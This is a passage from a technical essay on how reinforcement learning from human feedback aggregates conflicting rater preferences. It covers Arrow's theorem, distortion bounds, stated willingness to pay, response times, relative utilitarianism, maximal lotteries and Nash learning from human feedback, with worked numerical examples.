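If c appears in the comparison data 50 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards depend almost entirely on how a and b do against c. The majority rarely picks either one over c, and the curve is flat there, so its preference for a over b barely affects the win rates. The minority almost always picks b over c, so b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 5.1%. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and trains the model to produce it, even though b has a quarter of a's average utility.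 The Borda count's violation of independence lowers average welfare here, because comparisons with an unavailable answer determine how the two available ones are ranked.

The loss can grow exponentially with β. At β = 10, the ratio is about 200 for a similar population with a minority of 0.05%, provided that c dominates the data even more heavily. Gölz and colleagues show that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, no function of β limits RLHF's distortion. They consider this a concern for LMArena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

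Nash learning from human feedback keeps the guarantee of D in all these cases. It looks for a policy within the budget that no other such policy beats in expected comparisons. The best permitted policy is one of those opponents, so the straight-line argument still works. In the example, Nash learning compares a with b directly and produces a. The guarantee also holds when a penalty replaces the fixed budget, as it usually does in practice, and for other measures of distance from the reference model.

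This does not show that ordinary RLHF usually fails so badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the reference model tends to give. If rewards are capped, the distortion of RLHF in a representative case is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

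A match is natural in the basic procedure, where the starting model writes the answers that raters compare. It is less likely when a developer reuses old comparisons or takes answers from other models. The example with c depends on an extreme mismatch, because c appears throughout the data but almost never in the reference model's output.

### Two questions per rater

A developer who asks each rater more than one question can learn from how her answers correlate. Suppose each rater in the two earlier populations, both with a win rate of 58.5%, sees the same pair twice. If her two choices vary independently, 43% of raters in population 1 pick A both times, against 34% in population 2. The higher figure in population 1 shows that some of its raters favour A more reliably than others do.

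Asking twice about one pair still does not determine the average gap. If the minority in population 1 preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, both figures would barely change.

Extra data also doesn't help a rule that ignores which choices came from the same rater. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound D still applies, with any number of comparisons per rater, to every rule that has at most a 1/m chance of choosing an answer that loses to all others by majority, where m is the number of answers. These rules include the Borda count and maximal lotteries. In the 2.3% example, if the rivals are made very slightly better, the special answer loses to all of them by majority but still has the highest average utility. To do better there, a rule would have to favour an answer that loses every majority contest, which many people would find hard to accept in a vote.

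Stronger results are possible if utilities have a known structure. Ge and colleagues study a model in which an answer has features φ, a rater has weights θ, and her utility is the weighted sum θ·φ. They assume that every rater's weight vector has length 1, and that the developer can find a pair of answers whose features differ in any chosen direction q. A rater then picks the first answer whenever θ·q is positive. Under these conditions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility.

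This result is compatible with the two-population example because it relies on assumptions that the example did not make. If one rater were asked about every possible direction, the average of the directions to which she said yes would, by symmetry, point the same way as her θ, and its length would be the same for every rater. Averaging over many raters, each asked about one random direction, therefore gives a fixed multiple of the average θ, which determines the average utility of every answer. A rater whose weights were ten times longer would give the same replies, but the unit-length assumption rules her out. Raters in this model can care more about one pair of answers than another, but none can care more overall than any other, so the result assumes a common scale.

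One comparison per rater also can't show how unequally utility is spread. Suppose there are two features, and one population's weights are spread evenly over all directions. In another population, half the raters have weights θ and the other half have −θ. Every question splits both populations 50–50. Asking each rater about two perpendicular directions distinguishes the two populations, because 25% of the evenly spread population say yes to both questions, while in the divided population either half do or nobody does.

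The spread matters when a high average is not the only goal. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the raters 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 exceeds 3 × 1. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater determine the entire distribution of weights, including its spread, even when raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The number of raters required grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Bradley–Terry raters with linear utilities, again under structural conditions.

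### Best-of-three questions

Another option is to show each rater three answers and ask for the best. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each pair splits 50–50, just as it would if every rater were indifferent and chose at random. But when these raters pick the best of three, A and C get half the votes each and B gets none, whereas indifferent raters would give each answer a third.

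Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that questions of this kind identify essentially the whole distribution of utilities, in a model with its own structural assumptions. Such questions show how one person's preferences fit together, which can't be learned by asking each person about only one pair. Forced choices are still ambiguous, however. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between raters from cases where a rater had no clear preference but had to pick one option, and a split vote can reflect either or both.

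## Asking raters how strongly they prefer

A rater's choice between two answers does not show how strongly she prefers one. A developer can ask her directly, in dollars or on a rating scale, or can time her response and treat speed as a sign of strength. The developer can then add the resulting numbers across raters. But by Sen's theorem, even precise numbers do not escape Arrow's theorem without a common unit, so whether each method succeeds depends on how it sets that unit.

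### A theorem about one preference

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the fullest argument for collecting intensities. In its example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, each an improvement worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall.

They prove that no training algorithm can always find the most preferred model if its data show only which answer won each comparison. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but the first cares more about prompt 1 and the second about prompt 2. Their labels are identical however many comparisons they make, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

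This result does not answer Arrow's theorem, because the two developers are alternative possibilities, not members of a group. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference as a single developer's and state that they are not aggregating preferences across people. With only one person, it is right for that person to be the dictator in Arrow's sense. Their difficulty is that raters compare answers, while the developer needs to compare models. It would disappear if people could compare whole models directly, but Whitfill and Slocum think a rater might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

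The proof assumes that labels contain no noise. If choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, their frequencies would show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice. Raters would pick the better answer almost every time, whether it fixed an obvious spelling mistake or replaced dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements would look equally important if judged by choice frequencies.

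### The willingness-to-pay experiment

Their alternative is a standard question from experimental economics. A rater picks the better answer and then states the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five raters, some of them undergraduates and some experienced labellers from Upwork, gave over 25,000 of these values. They reported that stating a value made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. One value was 6.34, for replacing an error message with a proper explanation of data structures. Another was only 0.13, for a more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family".

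No money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing research in which stated and actual payments did not differ greatly. To train on the values, they replace the logistic loss with a squared error. If w is the stated value of moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model minimises the sum of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

They also apply this loss to direct preference optimization (DPO). On held-out pairs, the version trained on stated values predicted those values with 55.92% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This suggests that the values contain information missing from the choices, but the comparison favours the new method because only that model was trained to predict dollar values. Training on squared error would improve the result on this test even if the sizes of the stated values were largely noise.

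The other tests compared the models' behaviour.

| Test | Choices only | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that the rater prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Scores the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

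The experiment in the first row tests the theorem most directly. Raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which whole model they preferred. Using stated values and using choices alone gave different results in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, stated values led to a model the rater liked at least as well as the alternative 92% of the time, compared with 33% for choices alone. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

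In the remaining rows, training on stated values made the model better at comparisons that raters considered important and worse at matters of style, which is more a shift in priorities than a general improvement. Overall, both methods were barely better than chance at scoring the preferred answer higher. These figures also varied a lot with the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. At a tenth of the usual weight, the scores in the second row were 50% and 65%, and at two and a half times the usual weight both were 34%. In a simulation where the labels were exact reward differences, the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward, but real raters cannot supply labels that exact.

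### What a dollar measures

Whitfill and Slocum set out to learn one preference, but their raters agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items. Pooling the raters' values therefore aggregates conflicting preferences, and we can ask how the method would work as a voting rule.

Whitfill and Slocum assume throughout that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that an extra dollar is worth mᵢ units of utility to rater i however much she spends. If she prefers A to B by Δuᵢ units, she will pay up to Δuᵢ/mᵢ dollars for A. The two answers can then be ranked by adding these amounts across raters, with payments for B counted as negative. Like any other sum of utilities, this meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence, because the ranking can reverse when one rater will pay less for A than before, even if she still prefers it.

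Quasi-linearity means that mᵢ stays the same as one person spends money, but it can still differ between people. Suppose rater 1 would pay $10 for A over B, and rater 2 would pay $4 for B over A. The dollar total favours A. If rater 2 is poorer and a dollar matters three times as much to her, the utility gaps are in the ratio 10 to 12, and B has the higher total utility. We could not tell this from the two stated prices. Both raters would be better off with A if rater 1 paid rater 2 $5 to accept it, but training a model does not involve that payment.

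Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. They point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change the preference it represents. But dividing different raters' values by different constants does change the pooled total.

If rater 2 states low prices only because she is poor, the division corrects for it, since poverty shrinks all her prices by the same factor. But the division also removes any difference in how much raters care overall, so it assumes that everyone's preferences are, on the whole, equally strong. Whitfill and Slocum take some reassurance from the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the pooled values after this step, but that distribution can't be used to test the assumption, because it would be the same if one rater really cared ten times as much as the others.

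The spread also depends on which items a rater sees. Suppose rater 1 would pay $6 for A over B and her values have a standard deviation of $3, while rater 2 would pay $2 for B over A and hers have a standard deviation of $0.50. Dividing each gap by the rater's standard deviation gives 2 in favour of A and 4 in favour of B, so B ranks first. If rater 2 also judges a batch of answers with serious errors, her standard deviation might rise to $2. Her gap then falls to 1 and A ranks first, although neither rater has changed her mind about A or B. In the training data, no two raters judged the same item, so a wide spread could reflect strong feelings or an unusual batch.

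Some of the published values use a different unit. Raters gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and scored the other improvements relative to it. This avoids the problem of raters differing in wealth, but it works as a common unit only if the reference improvement matters equally to everyone.

### Rating scales and strength labels

Ratings are the older way to ask about strength of preference. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) objected to the then-standard practice of averaging people's ratings of generated text. They argued that the points on a five-point scale have an order but no fixed spacing, so a rater may see a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3. They cited a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the points as equally spaced, and only one gave a reason.

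Even when the points on a rating scale are equally spaced, average ratings can rank systems wrongly because raters have to round. Suppose a rater rounds her utility up to the next whole number. One system writes two texts that she values at 2.0 each, and another writes two that she values at 1.1 and 2.1. The first system has the higher average utility, 2.0 against 1.6, but its texts are both rated 2, while the second system's are rated 2 and 3, so the second has the higher average rating. A continuous scale avoids this problem.

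Giving raters the same scale doesn't ensure that they use the same units. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine one person who rates everything between 0 and 10 and another who rates everything between 90 and 100. This difference in level cancels out if both rate every text, but if they rate different texts, whatever the generous rater sees gets a higher score. A difference in range is a problem even when both rate everything, because a rater who uses scores from 0 to 100 has about ten times the influence of one who stays between 45 and 55.

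Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, drawing on a result by Craig Boutilier, state that averaging works if all raters agree on the best and worst outcomes and assign them the same two utilities. They suggest that translation might meet this condition, since an evaluator can show everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. Open-ended writing does not meet it, because people disagree about what the best text would be. Even if two raters agree on which texts are best and worst, one may care more than the other about the difference between those texts.

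Developers of language models have made limited use of strength labels. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to keep only the record of which answer won. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the logistic loss, so that the reward gap had to be larger when raters reported a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished at larger scale. Newer methods still have to convert labels into numbers. By default, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) turns strength levels 1, 2 and 3 into margins of 1, 2 and 3, which restores the equal spacing that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky questioned.

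Strength labels do seem to contain some information about a single rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to repeat some of their comparisons. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". With so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a larger test, applying their ranking method to MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. Using each annotator's stated preference strength ("slight" or "clear") raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement, like a win rate, counts how many annotators prefer each response and doesn't measure how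 strongly they prefer it.

### Response times

Most work on response times relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence and picks A if the total reaches +b first, or B if it reaches −b first. The evidence drifts towards A at speed v, which is her utility for A minus her utility for B. The boundary b represents her caution. She picks A with probability σ(2bv), as in Bradley–Terry, and her average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v.

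Response times remain informative even when a rater almost always picks the same option. With b = 1, she picks A 99.8% of the time when the utility gap is 3 and almost 100% of the time when it is 6, but her average response time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that, for linear rewards, estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when a developer uses choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are added. The paper's experiments with image preferences confirmed the advantage, but the response times were simulated. The paper also assumes that all raters share one reward function, so there are no conflicting preferences to aggregate.

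*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) does address conflict between raters, and presents response time as a way out of Arrow's theorem. It accepts that adding utilities requires some comparability across people, and proposes response time as the measure of preference intensity. Its method works even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

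The two earlier populations show how this is possible. Both have a 58.5% win rate for A, but in the first a minority strongly prefers B, while in the second everyone slightly prefers A. If b = 0.5, choices of B in the first population take about 31% less time on average than choices of A, because many choices of B come from the minority with strong preferences. In the second population, both choices take equally long, so response times can distinguish the two populations.

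Echenique and colleagues estimate the average gap by counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then multiplying that number by a weight that depends on the response time. They derive the weight so that the expected product equals v for every v. Averaging the products over raters then gives the average utility gap, whatever the mix of preferences. They infer b from how rare very fast responses are. With unlimited data, distortion falls to 1, below the minimum that Gölz and colleagues proved for choices alone.

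This result depends on all raters sharing the same boundary. With a utility gap of 1, a rater whose boundary is 0.5 takes 0.23 units of time on average, while a more cautious rater with a boundary of 1 takes 0.76. A method that assumes a common boundary would count some of that caution as indifference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt to new types of rater, but also fixes the same boundary for everyone.

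Measuring each rater's boundary separately wouldn't give us a common unit either, because the model also fixes the noise at 1 for every rater. Suppose rater 2 cares ten times as much as rater 1 about everything, but her evidence is ten times as noisy and she waits for ten times as much of it before choosing. Her choices and response times would follow the same pattern as rater 1's. Response times can help us estimate an average once we have assumed a common scale, but we can't use them to test that assumption.

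Real data give modest support so far. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights on money and delay matched that of the participants' average, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method reached about 0.998, while pooled Bradley–Terry levelled off at 0.993–0.994. Both scores were close to 1, and the target was itself an average of separate Bradley–Terry fits, which assumes that equal log-odds mean equal utility.

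Response times have proved harder to use with text. Kaufmann and colleagues' method performed poorly on real response times from MultiPref. They suspect that the extra questions annotators answered about each pair obscured the signal. Echenique and colleagues note that standard alignment datasets do not yet include response times.

### Giving every rater the same range

If no measurement gives a common unit, a developer can choose one by convention. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the utilities. Dhillon and Mertens proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that it is the only rule for aggregating preferences over lotteries that meets a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

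In this example, two raters have the same preferences and a third disagrees.

| Answer | Raters 1 and 2, each | Rater 3 | Total | Total without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

B wins by 2.2 to 2. If we drop C and rescale the utilities, B becomes the worst option for raters 1 and 2, so its utility for each of them falls from 0.6 to 0, and A wins by 2 to 1. Every rater prefers B to C, yet including C changes the winner from A to B. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out this sensitivity to inferior options in 1951.

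A developer could avoid this particular reversal by setting the scales once, using a permanent list of answers that includes C. Arrow's independence would still fail because raters who change their minds only about C can reverse the order of A and B, as with rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. By Sen's theorem, the rule must violate even independence on values, because it ignores each person's original scale, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

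Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's independence with a weaker condition, which requires only that adding or removing a redundant option not change the ranking of the others. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every person. Suppose all three raters find a new answer, D, exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Adding D doesn't change anyone's best or worst option, so the ranking of the others stays the same. C is not redundant, because raters 1 and 2 consider it worse than any lottery over A and B.

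*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives a reason to accept the weaker condition. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. The third option is an excellent compromise if α is close to 1, but nearly the worst option for both people if α is close to 0. Arrow's independence requires the same group ranking in both cases, because each person's order is the same. This is a good argument for considering intensity, but it does not show that everyone's range should count equally.

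Karni and Weymark list six earlier derivations of relative utilitarianism and add another. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that utilities scaled from 0 to 1 have appeared many times and critics have objected almost as often. An obvious objection is that someone who barely cares about the outcome gets the same range as someone whose health depends on it.

For language models, the result also depends on whether a developer rescales each rater's utilities separately for each prompt or over whole models. If a prompt has only two answers, rescaling by prompt gives 1 to the answer a rater prefers and 0 to the other, so the rule reduces to a majority vote and ignores intensity. Rescaling over whole models keeps some information about intensity, because each rater's utility gaps between the two answers then sum to 1 across all the prompts. Suppose rater 1 has gaps of 9 and 1 on two prompts, while rater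 2 disagrees with her on both and has gaps of 5 and 5. After rescaling, the gaps are 0.9 and 0.1 for rater 1 and 0.5 each for rater 2, so rater 1's preferred answer wins on the first prompt and rater 2's wins on the second. But if the developer adds a third prompt, on which rater 1 has a gap of 10 and rater 2 is indifferent, rater 1's rescaled gap on the first prompt falls to 0.45, and rater 2's preferred answer wins there too.

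## Randomised answers: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range sets a common unit by convention. Maximal lotteries need no such unit, because they use only the number of raters who prefer one answer to another. They give each answer a probability, which a language model can work with, instead of producing the group ranking that Arrow required. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that a model that answers at random in the right proportions can satisfy Arrow's conditions, and that developers should replace standard RLHF with training that aims for those proportions.

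### A lottery that no answer beats

Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals, which applies equally to 100 raters and four answers to a prompt.

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

The margin of one answer over another is the number of raters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. If 70 raters prefer A to B and 30 prefer B to A, A's margin over B is 40. Each entry in the margin matrix is the margin of the row's answer over the column's answer.

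| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D also loses to A and C, so no matter which answer a model always gives, a majority of raters would prefer another one.

Now treat the matrix as a game. Two players each pick an answer in secret, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's answer over the second's. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. As in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows your pick can beat it, so it pays to randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery at least breaks even on average against every pick. Such a lottery is a maximal lottery. If M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, a lottery p is maximal when

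Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every answer y,

where the sum runs over all answers x. It then also breaks even against every opposing lottery, whose result is an average of the results for single answers.

In the example, the maximal lottery gives A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. Its expected margins are:

- against A: 1/6 × (−40) + 2/3 × 10 = 0
- against B: 1/6 × 40 + 2/3 × (−10) = 0
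- against C: 1/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × 10 = 0
- against D: 1/6 × 80 + 1/6 × (−10) + 2/3 × 80 = 65

In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability because A beats B by the widest margin, even though C's own contests with A and B are close. If one answer beats all others by majority, the maximal lottery gives that answer every time.

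### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt let both individuals and the group have preferences over lotteries, and they don't require these preferences to be transitive. They assume continuity (a small change in a lottery does not reverse a strict preference) and convexity (if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is any mixture of the two). They also assume a form of symmetry, roughly that p's advantage over q is as large as q's disadvantage against p. The aggregation rule must then meet three conditions:

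- Pareto condition: if everyone likes lottery p at least as much as q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the group does too.
- Independence: the group's preferences over all lotteries on a given set of answers depend only on individuals' preferences over those same lotteries.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap preferences with each other. This is stronger than ruling out a dictator.

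The theorem assumes at least five answers and a rich domain of possible preferences. A rich domain treats all answers alike, includes total indifference, and includes the reverse of every preference it contains. It also lets a rater add a worse answer below any four without changing her preferences among those four. On such a domain, exactly one rule can meet all three conditions. The group prefers p to q when

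Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. In other words, draw one answer from p, one from q and a rater at random. The group prefers p if the rater is more likely to prefer the answer from p than the one from q. The best lotteries under this collective preference are the maximal lotteries.

The rule gives up Arrow's social-ordering condition. It compares single answers by majority rule, so the group still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the maximal lottery as the top lottery in the rule's ranking, but in general there is no such ranking.

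Brandl and Brandt defend this concession by arguing that transitivity matters mainly because it guarantees a best option. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that if the available options include all mixtures, continuous and convex preferences also guarantee a best option, even if they contain cycles. The resulting choices are also consistent, because a lottery that is best in a large set remains best in any smaller set that still contains it. If we drop D, for example, the lottery over A, B and C stays the same. This argument is strong for a language model, which needs a distribution over answers but doesn't need a complete ranking of them. Arrow himself suggested in 1951 that treating probability distributions as options might resolve the paradox.

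### What raters must think of lotteries

Giving up transitivity is not enough, because the theorem also restricts how each rater may compare lotteries. She must prefer p to q exactly when p is more likely than q to give her the answer she likes better.

Suppose a rater ranks three answers to a medical question in the order A, B, C. A and B are both correct, A is slightly better worded, and C recommends a dangerous dose. The theorem requires her to prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, because the lottery is more likely than not to give her an answer she ranks above B. Another rater who has the same ranking but thinks B is almost as bad as C must also prefer the lottery. If A and C are equally likely, both raters must be indifferent between the lottery and B.

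In the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, a rater's indifference point measures how far B lies from A and C on her own scale. Here that point is one half for everyone who ranks the answers A, B, C, so it contains no information about intensity. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that Arrow's conditions rule out individual intensities in their framework.

Brandl and Brandt prove that this restriction is unavoidable when there are at least four answers. No rule meets the three conditions on a rich domain that includes any other kind of lottery preference, even if the group's preferences may be cyclic. This excludes people who maximise expected utility, unless each of them sorts the answers into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each class. If all raters do this and the group must also maximise expected utility, the only rule that meets the conditions is approval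 voting, which ranks answers by how many people find them acceptable. This ranking is transitive, but a rater who finds both A and B acceptable can't express a preference between them.

The required preferences can be cyclic even for one person. Suppose a rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 40% and D with probability 60%.
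- r gives B with probability 60% and D with probability 40%.

She prefers p to q because C beats q's answer 60% of the time. She prefers q to r because q gives the better answer 40% of the time and r 36%, with a tie otherwise. She prefers r to p because r gives B, which beats C, 60% of the time.

Some people seem to choose this way. Brandl and Brandt cite a 2018 study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant experimental evidence for such preferences, including the cycles. This makes the assumption more plausible for some choices between gambles, but it does not show that raters would accept a 49% chance of dangerous advice for slightly better wording.

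### What independence protects

The independence condition is also narrower than the phrase "robust to irrelevant alternatives" suggests. Suppose the 20 raters who ranked the answers B, A, C, D switch to A, B, C, D. A's margin over B rises from 40 to 80, and no other margin changes. C's probability in the maximal lottery rises from 2/3 to 4/5, while A's and B's each fall from 1/6 to 1/10. C was four times as likely as A and is now eight times as likely, although no rater changed their order of A and C.

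This does not violate the theorem's independence condition, which covers the group's preference between A and C, not how often a model gives each answer. The group preferred C to A by a margin of 10 before the change, and it still does. But the probabilities determine which answers users see. The 20 raters like C less than A or B, yet their honest change of mind made the model give C more often. The rule is therefore open to misreporting, since they could have prevented the increase by reporting their old preferences.

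Removing an answer can have a similar effect. If we drop B, C beats the only serious rival left, so the model gives C every time. Dropping D changes nothing because the lottery never gives D.

The group's preference between two lotteries can reverse even when no rater's preference between them does. Suppose lottery p gives A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%, and the alternative is B for certain. Two raters rank the answers A, B, C, so each prefers p, which beats B 60% of the time and loses 40% of the time. A third rater puts B first. The net margins for p are 0.2, 0.2 and −1, which sum to −0.6, so the group prefers B. If the first two raters now move C above B, they still prefer p to B, but their margins rise to 1 each. The sum becomes 1, and the group prefers p. Brandl and Brandt's independence condition allows this reversal because the raters' preferences over other lotteries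 on A, B and C have changed. They note that a stricter condition forbidding such reversals would turn their theorem back into an impossibility result.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Computing a maximal lottery directly requires the win rate of every answer against every other, which is impractical for open-ended text. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to approximate the lottery by training.

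The first step replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y. Because it scores pairs, it can represent a cycle, which a single score per answer cannot. Given enough data, it also learns the pooled win rate of each pair regardless of how often other pairs appear in the data, unlike a Bradley–Terry fit.

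The second step sets up a game between two policies, where a policy is a model's distribution over answers. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a random rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that π* is a maximal lottery. If we count each indifferent rater as half a vote for each side, a win rate of P gives a margin of 2P − 1 as a share of all raters, so maximising the worst-case win rate also maximises the worst-case margin. Halpern and colleagues state that the equivalence holds when the prompt is fixed, the set of answers is finite and there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

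The third step is the training itself. A policy that trains only against its current self may circle around the equilibrium, moving towards A, then towards C because C beats A, then towards B. The average of all past policies can still converge, but storing many copies of a language model is expensive. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by choosing an opponent partway between the current policy πₜ and a fixed reference policy μ:

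πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the pull towards the reference. The next policy gives more weight to answers that do well against this opponent:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)).

In practice, the model and the opponent each write an answer, and the preference model estimates the probability that the model's answer wins. Apart from the pull towards the reference, training makes that answer more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below.

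Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty of strength τ, so a developer can discard the earlier policies. With suitably shrinking steps, the policy's KL divergence from that equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). However, the maximal lottery corresponds to τ = 0, where the bound becomes infinite. Even at τ = 0.01, it takes a million steps to bring the bound down to 0.08.

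Their first experiment trained models to summarise text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The 2026 review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites this figure. A variant trained only against the starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues say these experiments were not meant to show superiority, because the two approaches learn from different kinds of model, whose quality affects the result.

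### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about voting properties by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. For each artificial population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each recording which of two randomly drawn colours a randomly drawn person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, which is related to Nash learning. In Self-Play Preference Optimization, the model generates several answers, and each answer's reward is its win rate against the others.

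| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people in a majority cycle | One arbitrary colour, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The first population is the one from the earlier five-rater example, where the Bradley–Terry fit ranked R first although a majority preferred B. Here the fault carried over to the trained model's answers, but self-play avoided it.

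The set-up made success easier than it would be in deployment. Training carried no penalty for departing from the starting model, and a tenth of each self-play batch was drawn evenly from the three colours, so exploration never stopped. The win rates for self-play came straight from the dataset, so no preference model had to generalise to unseen text, whereas the RLHF copy had to learn a reward model.

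Comparing the first two rows tested independence, and self-play passed because blue beats both rivals by majority. Self-play would have failed with the cyclic population. If we remove one of its three colours, one of the remaining two beats the other by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery changes from choosing each colour a third of the time to choosing the majority winner every time.

### Training chatbots

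In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight chatbots with a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, another method derived from the same game. They tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with an opponent's and the results are corrected for answer length. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds of training, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

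These gains are not evidence about Arrow's theorem. In each round, a single annotator model scored several answers to each prompt from 0 to 6, and the method trained on pairs whose scores differed enough. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the fresh comparisons for a prompt never contained the cycles that a maximal lottery is supposed to resolve. Tsai and colleagues confirm that they did not test intransitive preferences. They also evaluated individual models from the training run, whereas the method's convergence guarantee applies to an even mixture of all of them.

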